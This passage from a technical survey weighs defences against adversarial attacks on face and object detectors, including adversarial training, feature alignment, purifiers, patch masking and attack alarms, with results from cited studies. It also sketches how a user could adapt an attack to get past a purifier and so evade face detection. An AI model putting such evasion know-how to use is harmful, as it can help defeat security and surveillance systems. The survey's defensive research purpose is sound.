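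They then compared three detectors with very different heads on COCO, a larger dataset with 80 object classes. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, FCOS is a single-stage detector without anchor boxes, and DN-DETR uses a transformer. The table gives mAP on clean images before the slash and mAP under the attack on classification, with a bound of 4, after it.

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
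|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three detectors are within 2.5 points of each other under attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size, adds 4 to 7 points to each. ConvNeXt-T was also more robust as an image classifier, so a developer can get some idea of a detector's robustness from its backbone before building the detector.

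Li, Chen and Hu also tested attacks computed on one hardened detector against the others. The attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with different backbones. This supports the explanation that FacePoison transfers among PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD because they share a backbone. Backbone size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two backbones have similar numbers of weights.

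### From robust outputs to robust features

FacePoison's loss depends only on backbone features, so the natural defense is to make the backbone robust. Hardening the head alone would leave those features just as easy to disturb. It could only train the head to detect faces from disturbed features, which is difficult if the information about the face is already gone.

A small experiment by Li, Chen and Hu suggests that hardening matters most in the earlier layers of the backbone. They divided a ResNet-50 classifier into an earlier and a later half with about the same number of weights, then trained one half adversarially and froze the other. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% with the earlier half hardened and 9.9% with the later half hardened. They explain that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. This explanation also fits FacePoison, which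 can do nearly all its damage using only the deepest of its three layers. Less of the perturbation would reach that layer if the early layers suppressed it.

But Li, Chen and Hu measured robustness only with attacks on the detector's output losses, so their results don't show whether their detectors would withstand a feature-layer attack. If no perturbation within a bound of 8 could make a detector fail, FacePoison couldn't either, because it is limited to the same perturbations. A test can't establish that no such perturbation exists, because another search method may find one that the test missed.

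The way an attack searches for perturbations has made a large difference before. A smaller step size was enough to break AARD. On ordinary face detectors, the first version of FacePoison, which minimises a loss on the features, lowered F1 further than SSOD did by attacking the outputs. FacePoison therefore found perturbations that SSOD had missed, and a search on the features could do the same against a hardened detector.

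A straightforward experiment could test whether adversarial training hardens the feature layers. A developer could give S3FD an adversarially trained VGG16 backbone and complete the training recipe on labelled faces. An attacker with the new weights would then compute FacePoison and an output-level attack from scratch, both with a bound of 8 and many small steps. The results should include recall, the number of false boxes, and the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, each reported separately. If the similarity stays high and the detector still finds the faces, the backbone is resisting the attack. If the features change a lot but the detector still finds the faces, the protection comes from the head, and a different attack on the features might remove it.

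Light face detectors may be harder to protect. Both robust backbones in the COCO tests have more than 20 million weights, while the light version of RetinaFace takes up one megabyte. A network that small may lack the capacity to learn both ordinary detection and resistance to attacks.

### Training the features directly

Feature alignment puts the features themselves into the training loss. Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation*, start with an ordinary trained detector and make two copies. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed, while the other, the student, trains on clean and attacked images. Besides the usual detection loss, the student has to reduce three distances:

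$$\lVert S(x^{adv})-T(x)\rVert,\qquad \lVert S(x^{adv})-S(x)\rVert,\qquad \lVert S(x)-T(x)\rVert$$

$S$ and $T$ are the features that the student and the teacher compute. Reducing the first two distances pulls the features of the attacked image towards those of the clean one. Reducing the third keeps the student's clean features close to the teacher's, which protects accuracy on clean images. An earlier version of feature alignment, by another group, lacked this third distance. Xu and colleagues apply the loss to the layers between the backbone and the head that combine features from several scales, and they weight objects and background separately.

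The PASCAL VOC tests used the GFLV2 detector with a small ResNet-18 backbone. The scores are average precision in per cent, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are lower than scores at 0.5 alone.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 51.1 | 5.9 |
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7 | 10.4 |
| Earlier feature alignment | 49.4 | 11.2 |
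| Feature alignment with all three distances | 52.2 | 12.4 |

The new method doubles the score under attack and slightly improves the score on clean images. But the attacks were weak. The right-hand column averages scores under attacks of one, two and four steps, whereas Li, Chen and Hu used 20. On COCO, detectors with ordinary training still scored 5.2 to 8.5 under the strongest attack that Xu and colleagues report. The 20-step attack left other ordinary detectors with 0.5 or less on the same measure, even though its distortion bound was smaller. Under Xu and colleagues' attack, feature alignment gained only 1.7 to 3.2 points over ordinary training. Stronger attacks are therefore needed to test whether it improves robustness without lowering the score on clean images.

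The training images also came from an attack on the detection loss. The student learns to pull features back from wherever that attack pushes them, but never meets the perturbation that would push them furthest. A developer who wanted to stop FacePoison could change the inner problem to

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert S(x+\delta)-T(x)\rVert$$

and train the student to keep even this distance small. That would match the defence to the attack much more closely. However, some changes in the features are harmless to detection, and resisting all of them could cost more ordinary accuracy than resisting only those that matter.

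### Limiting how far features can move

Another approach limits the effect of any perturbation through the design of the network, without attacking it in training. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, built a version of SSD that controls the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify the distance between two inputs. A network $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

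$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

for every image and every perturbation. The length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each double distances could together magnify a change 1,024 times. If no layer magnifies distances, the whole network can't either.

LipSSD constrains the weights of its convolution layers so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs, and it replaces other parts that would lose too much information under this constraint. One pooling layer can still triple distances, and the part of the head that places the bounding boxes is unconstrained. The constraint also rules out ordinary pretrained backbones, which may reduce accuracy. Developers can trade accuracy for robustness by changing a single setting in the classification loss.

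Lébé and colleagues report that, even without adversarial training, LipSSD still finds objects that an attack hides from an ordinary SSD. When they trained both detectors adversarially, LipSSD scored up to 15 points higher than the SSD against attacks not used in training. This is promising for defending against feature-layer attacks, because the limit on how much the features can change holds whatever loss the attacker chooses.

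The difficulty is how loose the limit becomes on a large image. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 8 becomes 8/255. If an attacker changes every value of a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels by that amount, the length of the perturbation is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3\times640\times640}\approx 34.8$$

So even if a network never magnifies distances, its features can move by about 35. If the clean features in some layer have a length of 100, a shift of 35 can turn them by up to 20 degrees, which lowers their cosine similarity to about 0.94. If their length is 50, the same shift can turn them by up to 44 degrees and lower the similarity to about 0.71. FacePoison is designed to lower this similarity, and it can do so much further in the second case.

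In one published example, the attack on LipSSD has a length of 2. Spread evenly over SSD's usual input of 300 by 300 pixels, an attack of that length changes each value by about 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing each value by 8 gives a length of about 16. These lengths are worst-case limits on how far the features can move, and a real attack may move them much less. But at FacePoison's strength, the limit is too loose to guarantee protection, so any protection would have to come from how the network behaves in practice.

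### Patches need their own training

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors on visible patterns and small perturbations together to protect them from patches. It places a strong pattern at a random position on about half of the objects and adds a perturbation of at most 4 to every pixel. It divides each pattern into 64 pieces and keeps the half where the gradient is largest, because changes there affect the loss most. The detector starts with a robust backbone, as in the recipe by Li, Chen and Hu.

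The tests used Faster R-CNN to detect people. AdvPatch is a square patch, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover clothing. The table gives average precision in per cent under attacks computed with full knowledge of each detector.

| Training | Clean photos | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Robust backbone, small perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
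| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowers the detector's score on clean photos by less than a point and protects far better than ordinary training against all three attacks. The training never included full clothing patterns, so some of the protection carried over to a new kind of attack. These tests were digital, but in four videos of people wearing printed clothing, the hardened detector also found the wearers in most frames.

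The two ingredients depend on each other. Training with patches alone gave 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no hardening, and almost nothing against the clothing.

Training on small perturbations alone can make a detector more vulnerable to some attacks. It lowered FCOS's score against AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9, although it improved the scores against both clothing patterns. It raised DN-DETR's score against AdvPatch from 2.4 to 23.5 but left its scores against the clothing patterns close to zero. These results are another reason not to assume that robustness to output-level perturbations extends to FacePoison.

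The size of face patches may make it harder to train detectors against them. On a square box, PBCAT's training pattern has sides 0.4 times as long as the box's, and after the method discards half of the pieces, what remains covers about 8% of the box. Ma and colleagues found that small face patches lose their effect quickly, so a wearer is likely to use a larger one. But when Li, Zhu and colleagues doubled the sides of the training pattern, the detector's score fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. They suspect that a large pattern destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Training on faces that are half covered could cause the same problem.

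### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Once an operator installs a hardened detector, an attacker can compute a new patch against it. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated five rounds of this contest in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, using YOLOv10 to detect people. In each round, they computed patches against the current detector, then trained a new detector on images containing those patches.

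In the simplest version, each detector trained on only one new patch. Average precision stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 on clean images and fell to 0.52 when plain grey squares covered part of the body. Patches with a computed pattern lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Patches from later rounds lowered it more, on average, than those from the first.

When detectors trained on three new patches per round, they resisted those patches but became worse at resisting the ones from the round before. Training on the patches from all earlier rounds solved this. Even so, Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone can't efficiently harden a detector against such patches.

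This result is less hopeful than PBCAT's, and the training method may explain some of the difference. Bayer and colleagues computed a few patches, then held them fixed while the detector trained. Their largest set has only 15 patches, three from each of five rounds, and a detector can learn to recognise those without learning to withstand new ones. PBCAT keeps updating its patterns as the weights change, which is much closer to the two-level problem.

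Bayer and colleagues also found that patches computed against hardened detectors work better on other detectors than first-round patches do. An attacker could therefore use a public hardened detector to prepare a patch for a secret one. This gives an operator who hardens a detector a reason to keep its weights private.

### When the lost accuracy is worth it

The formula by Raff and colleagues gives the largest loss of accuracy, $z$, at which hardening still pays. It assumes that a hardened model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and the detectors here clearly don't. Let $R$ be the share of attacks that the hardened model withstands, and keep the assumption that the ordinary model withstands none. Setting the two expected costs equal then gives

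$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,R}{c_n(1-p)}$$

In the earlier border example, one face in 10,000 was an attack, and a successful attack was 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error. The acceptable loss under the original formula was 8.6 percentage points. If the hardened detector withstands only 32% of attacks, it falls to 3.2 points.

We can make a rough comparison by treating average precision as if it were accuracy. Hardening lowered the score of Li, Chen and Hu's Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC by 10.7 points, and the hardened model scored 32.2 under attack, so hardening would not be worthwhile even at this border. PBCAT lowered the score on photos of people by 0.8 points, and the hardened detector scored 77.6 against AdvPatch. Hardening would then be worthwhile for any loss up to 7.8 points, and PBCAT's loss is well below that.

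A face detector resembles the second case in that it looks for a single kind of object and can't confuse one class with another. Its loss of accuracy might therefore be closer to one point than to eleven. Small faces are the main reason for doubt. On COCO, the Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 lost 38% of its average precision on small objects and 23% on large ones, even on images that hadn't been attacked. If faces follow the same pattern, hardening would reduce accuracy more for a street camera than for one at an entry gate, where people stand close to the lens.

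## Whether attacks can be filtered out or noticed before detection

Many operators buy a face detector they cannot retrain, which rules out adversarial training. They can still add separate software that cleans each image before detection, covers suspicious patches, or raises an alarm when an image shows signs of an attack.

### Compression, resizing and blur

The simplest way to clean an image is to discard fine detail. JPEG compression, for example, removes small variations that people barely notice, and an adversarial perturbation consists partly of such variations. Social media platforms also compress and resize photos, so they may weaken a perturbation that someone added before uploading.

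When Zhu and colleagues compressed FacePoison images to quality 50 out of 100, F1 stayed around 10%, compared with 94.0% to 98.7% on clean images. Shrinking the images to as little as half their size changed F1 only slightly. The attack also kept most of its effect under mild blurring and under random noise with a standard deviation of up to 15, even though such noise is often stronger than the perturbation.

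Halving an image's width and height weakens a perturbation much less than distance from a live camera does. Halving averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, so a perturbation of 8 typically keeps a strength of about 4 even if its values are independent. Ada-DIM++ also transforms the image at random while computing the perturbation, which may help the perturbation survive processing. Zhu and colleagues didn't run plain BIM through the same tests, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

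Zhu and colleagues also imitated the processing that Facebook and Twitter apply to uploads. F1 stayed between 0.6% and 5.9%, almost the same as without processing. This is good news for people who want to protect their photos, but the simulation ran offline, and a platform can change its processing at any time.

### A purifier trained on disturbed features

A purifier is a model that tries to remove a perturbation from an image before the image reaches the detector. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) presents one called the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP). NRP's training method resembles FacePoison in reverse.

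Training starts with a clean photo $x$ and a VGG network with fixed weights. The software adds random noise to the photo, then changes the pixels within a distortion bound to move the VGG features as far as possible from their values for the clean photo. The noise gives the gradient a starting direction, as random masking does in FacePoison.

The purifier $P$ then receives the disturbed photo $x'$ and learns to repair it by minimising

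$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda\,\big|F(x)-F(P(x'))\big| + \gamma\,\lVert P(x')-x\rVert_2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{critic}$$

$F$ stands for the VGG features. The feature term, which averages the differences between repaired and clean features, has the largest weight ($\lambda = 1$). The pixel term ($\gamma = 0.01$) keeps the repaired photo close to the original and encourages smoothness. The last term ($\alpha = 0.005$) comes from a critic, another network trained to distinguish original photos from repaired ones, and it pushes the purifier to restore realistic texture. When Naseer and colleagues removed the feature term, training failed to produce a useful purifier.

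The formula contains no labels, boxes or scores, so an operator can put the same purifier in front of any detector. Zhu and colleagues did this with their five detectors. The last row of the table shows the share of the lost F1 that NRP recovered.

| F1 in per cent | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S3FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.0 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| FacePoison | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
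| FacePoison, then NRP | 54.5 | 72.5 | 86.2 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 58 | 74 | 87 | 79 | 82 |

Zhu and colleagues write that NRP "partially mitigates" their attack. That is fair for RetinaFace but understates the result on the three VGG16 detectors, where NRP undoes at least about four fifths of the damage. NRP may do best there because it was trained to restore the features of a VGG network. It's also possible that NRP's changes to a face harm the two lightweight detectors more.

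The remaining damage is serious for an operator. S3FD's score of 78.5% could mean that it finds about 65% of the faces and reports no false ones, or that it finds every face but adds about 55 false boxes per 100 faces. A police force searching an archive for one person would be unhappy with the missed faces but could tolerate the false boxes.

A deepfake maker has less reason to worry about either. Even in the worse case, 1,000 treated photos with one face each would yield about 650 usable faces, and NRP's code is public. FacePoison therefore offers little protection against someone who runs a purifier, unless the user designs the perturbation to survive it.

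Zhu and colleagues also give no scores for clean images after NRP. An operator needs those scores because she can't tell in advance which images contain a perturbation, so she has to run NRP on all of them. If NRP blurs small faces, the detector will miss some of them even when no one is attacking it.

### Purifying with a diffusion model

Most newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds enough noise to the attacked image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. In tests of image classifiers, including tests on celebrity portraits, DiffPure beat the best adversarial training methods of the time, often by a large margin.

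The difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. Too little leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much destroys details that the model then has to generate. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, describe this as an inherent trade-off and train the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images directly into clean ones. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, think earlier methods used too little noise, so they add more and correct the result to keep it close to the original. They also call existing diffusion purifiers "impractically slow", and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same complaint.

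These trade-offs look worse for a face detector than for a classifier. A classifier usually has one large object to recognise, but a face in a crowd may be 16 pixels wide. Noise strong enough to hide a perturbation could also hide the eyes and mouth, and the diffusion model might then replace the face with something else. A live camera recording 30 frames a second also leaves only 33 milliseconds to process each frame, so diffusion purifiers are better suited to a police photo search or a scraper, which can take longer.

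*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* notes that purification is also weak against attacks that aren't limited to small changes. A printed patch is one such attack, and its strong, large-scale pattern can survive noise that would mask a perturbation of 8, so patches need a different defence.

### Covering the patch

In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) blank out the patch using MaskNet, a small network placed in front of an ordinary detector. MaskNet outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the software multiplies each pixel by its number, so 1 leaves a pixel unchanged and 0 turns it black.

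MaskNet learns through adversarial training, but the detector's weights stay fixed:

$$\min_{\xi}\;\max_{p}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'\odot g(x';\xi)),\,y\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the image with patch $p$ on it, $g$ is MaskNet with weights $\xi$, $f$ is the detector, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker knows MaskNet's weights when computing the patch, so the defense can't depend on keeping them secret, and MaskNet has to remove the patch.

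The table gives mAP on COCO for the detector YOLOv3. The attack places one 80-by-80-pixel patch at a random position. The last row shows results for a patch computed in 30 steps.

| | No defence | Adversarially trained detector | MaskNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 52.3 | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| Patch of random noise | 48.1 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Computed patch | 26.1 | 41.9 | 46.8 |

MaskNet barely lowers the score on clean images, and it brings the score under attack to within two points of the score with a harmless noise patch. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the patch covering objects. Thirty steps is a short attack, though. It is encouraging that the score hardly fell between 20 steps and 30, but an attack with more steps or a different step size could still lower it further.

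Masking a patch can remove the effect of its computed pattern but can't restore the skin underneath. A patch on someone's cheeks always overlaps the face, unlike a randomly placed patch, which often misses the objects in the picture. Even a perfect mask would therefore leave a black area on the face, and the detector would have to find the face from what is left. In Yang and colleagues' tests, covering part of each face with plain noise was enough to make the detector miss more faces.

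Chiang and colleagues criticise other defences for assuming that patches don't overlap their targets, since people under surveillance can wear patches on their clothes. One such defence trains the detector to use only the features inside each box. It scored 15.7 against the computed patch, which was worse than using no defence.

Patches can also be hard to find. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists smooth patterns, irregular shapes and heavy overlap with the target as weak points of methods that locate and remove patches, including MaskNet. In its tests, a smooth texture got past a filter that looks for rough areas, and a realistic patch with an irregular outline defeated a method designed for square ones. Makeup is smooth and irregularly shaped, so it might be harder to find than a printed square.

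### A guarantee with conditions

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) removes the patch without having to find it. The software draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side at a time and runs an ordinary detector on the other. Some of these masks are bound to cover the whole patch, and the detector can then find the object in the rest of the picture. Since many masked images show the same object, the software also removes duplicate boxes in a way that an attacker can't exploit.

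This design makes possible a mathematical guarantee that testing with particular attacks cannot provide. For each object, a certification procedure checks whether any attacker within stated limits could hide it. If none could, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The guarantee covers only objects that pass the procedure. The method deals only with patches that hide objects, so the guarantee doesn't cover false faces. It doesn't apply to FacePoison either, because FacePoison changes pixels across the whole image, so every remaining half would still contain some of the perturbation.

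The guarantee is also weaker when the patch overlaps the face. Suppose a face is 100 pixels wide and 120 high, and a patch covers the nose and both cheeks, from column 15 to column 85 and from row 50 to row 90. A vertical line that removes the whole patch leaves a strip of the face only 15 pixels wide. A horizontal line just above the patch leaves the eyes and forehead, and one just below leaves the chin. The face can pass only if the detector recognises it from one of these pieces. If the patch were on a wall next to the person, a line could remove it and leave the entire face visible.

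The masks also slow detection, because with ten vertical and ten horizontal lines, the detector would have to run 40 extra times on every frame.

### Comparing two models

Instead of repairing the image, an operator can try to notice the attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, proposed running two different models on the same image and checking whether they agree. Their pairs consist of an object detector and a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. An object counts as a match if both models give it the same label and their boxes overlap by at least half. Their consistency score simplifies to

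$$C = \frac{2m}{n_{det}+n_{seg}}$$

where $m$ is the number of matches and $n_{det}$ and $n_{seg}$ are the numbers of objects that the two models report. If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation model reports 8, and 6 of them match, $C$ is 0.67. If an attack makes the detector report 60 objects and only 3 match, $C$ falls to 0.09, and the software raises an alarm when $C$ is below a chosen threshold. This is the F1 score again, with one model's output in place of the boxes that people drew.

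Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs on 1,000 road scenes, using a 40-step attack with a distortion bound of 16. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Every pair scored above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999.

Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar designs and the same type of backbone. Attacks transfer easily between such models, so both report wrong objects, but the number, labels and sizes of those objects don't match. When the backbones differ, the attack often fools only one model, so the outputs stay closer together.

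The method also worked on a printed stop sign with a computed pattern. As a test car approached, the detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the software recorded the attack.

Hidden faces would be harder to notice than disturbed road scenes. Suppose a patch hides one face in a crowd of 20 from the detector, but the second model still finds all 20. The score is then 38/39, or 0.97, which looks normal. If the patch hides a lone face from both models, there are no detections to compare. Faces also have only one label, so the models cannot disagree about labels. An operator would have to react to every unmatched face instead of the overall score, much as in the cross-check of face and person detectors, and would get more false alarms.

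Wu and colleagues compare frames instead of models. One version of their system tracks objects through a video and switches on a stronger defence when an object suddenly disappears. The system may never start tracking a person who wears a patch from the moment she enters the picture, so it would have no disappearance to notice. But if the patch fails in a few frames, her face would appear and then vanish, which is suspicious.

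### An alarm trained on harmless noise

A developer can also train a network to recognise attacked images, usually by showing it examples of known attacks, but it may then miss new ones. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained such a network on faces attacked with FGSM. It caught 99.9% of the faces from one closely related attack, 49.2% from another, and none from an attack that adds realistic makeup.

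One detection method uses no attacks in training. Instead, software adds three kinds of artificial disturbance to real faces: noise that varies from pixel to pixel, noise in small blocks, and faint patches of colour around the eyes, nose and mouth. A network learns to distinguish these faces from untouched ones. It divides each face into a 7 by 7 grid and bases its decision on the most suspicious area, because averaging over the whole face could hide a few odd pixels.

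On one collection of face photos, the attack detector's AUC was at least 0.997 for all eight gradient attacks tested. On a second, more varied collection, it ranged from 0.917 to 0.997 for those attacks and was 0.966 and 0.897 for two attacks that use generative networks. However, an attack detector trained on the first collection failed on attacked faces from the second. Footage from a real camera differs from both collections, so an operator would probably need to train an attack detector on their own footage.

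The larger problem for face detection is that this alarm runs only on faces that a detector has already found and aligned, so it can't check a face that the detector missed. The tests used attacks on a matcher. A developer could train a similar network on whole images, where invisible perturbations might still leave traces, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

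Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a city's cameras record a million faces a day, ten of them belong to people attacking the system, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary faces. The operator gets about 10,000 false alarms a day and ten real ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes about 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten people.

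The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be genuine. The AUC is a poor guide to how an alarm performs at that rate. The table shows the share of attacks that an alarm would catch if its scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | Attacks caught with 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
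| 0.999 | 98% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 3% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but an AUC of 0.95 is much less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues report that their alarm caught 99.9% of attacked images with one of their best pairs, but they don't say what share of clean images it flagged at the same setting. Without that figure, an operator can't estimate how much work false alarms would create.

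False alarms matter less at gates and in bulk photo collection. A gate that handles 1,000 travellers a day would send ten of them to a staffed desk unnecessarily, which is tolerable. A scraper can run a purifier on each flagged photo or discard it. Alarms are therefore more practical there than on street cameras, where a missed face is hardest to notice.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Results like NRP's come from tests against attacks that did not take the defence into account. Many defences that looked strong have failed against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

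According to *Recent Advancements in Self-Supervised Paradigms for Visual Feature Representation* (2021), Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that JPEG compression, coarser colour values and two other ways of processing images relied on obfuscated gradients, and that an attacker with full knowledge could easily break these defences. A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the underlying weakness. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded numbers the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and a simple attack gets stuck. The attacker can get around this by compressing the image as usual but calculating the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. If the defence resizes images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes.

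Zhu and colleagues call NRP an "adaptive attack" on FacePoison, which reverses the usual meaning. They computed the perturbation without NRP and then applied NRP to the perturbed image. A user who expected NRP could minimise FacePoison's loss on the purified image $P(x^{adv})$ instead of on $x^{adv}$, since NRP is a neural network and gradients pass through it. The scores of 54.5% to 86.2% would probably fall, but nobody knows by how much. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) describes an attack that fools classifiers behind NRP more often than earlier attacks, although its perturbations come from different networks.

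Diffusion purifiers resisted attack for longer. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), general-purpose attacks on defences had failed against them because the purifier's many steps make gradients vanish or explode, use a lot of memory and involve randomness. These problems make gradients hard to calculate, but they don't prove that the purified image is safe. *DiffAttack* addressed each problem and succeeded against the purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) likewise evaluates purifiers only against attackers with full knowledge, because that is the hardest case for the defender.

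The perturbation in a published photo is fixed at upload, so it can't be tailored to a purifier that appears later. A purifier that fails against adaptive attacks may therefore still be good enough for a scraper.

Chen and colleagues attacked their own alarm with perturbations optimized to fool both models and to increase agreement between the models' candidate boxes. The table shows the results for one pair of models.

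| Attack | Detector's mAP | Segmentation model's mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both models, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack still ruins both outputs, and the consistency score recovers about halfway to its normal value. The AUC stayed at 0.95 when Chen and colleagues gave agreement a very large weight. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with that AUC would miss half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, though they regard the result as a success. They also admit that their attack's loss could be better, so a more skilful attacker might do more damage.

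Alarms trained to flag attacked images can fail completely when an attack also targets them. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) tested such alarms alongside classifiers of small images. The alarms' AUC was 1.00 against an ordinary attack but averaged between 0.00 and 0.13 against attacks that targeted both the classifier and the alarm. An AUC below 0.5 means the alarm tends to rate attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The attacks on both networks are designed so that fooling one doesn't interfere with fooling the other. One version works only on whichever network it hasn't fooled yet, while a second removes the part of each step against one network that would undo progress against the other.

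Lapid and colleagues then applied adversarial training only to the alarm, so the classifier's accuracy on clean images did not change. The alarm's average AUC under the same adaptive attacks rose to between 0.98 and 0.99. With the alarm set to flag 5% of clean images, the attackers' success rate fell from 84–98% to at most 2%.

This is the most encouraging result for alarms, but it comes from pictures of single objects and house numbers, with an alarm that flags one clean image in twenty. At that rate, a system scanning a million faces a day would raise 50,000 false alarms daily. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps. Either a robust alarm or obfuscated gradients would have that effect, and only testing with a different kind of attack could show which was responsible. Wang and colleagues' face alarm has not yet been tested even against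 the adaptive attacks that broke the unhardened alarms.
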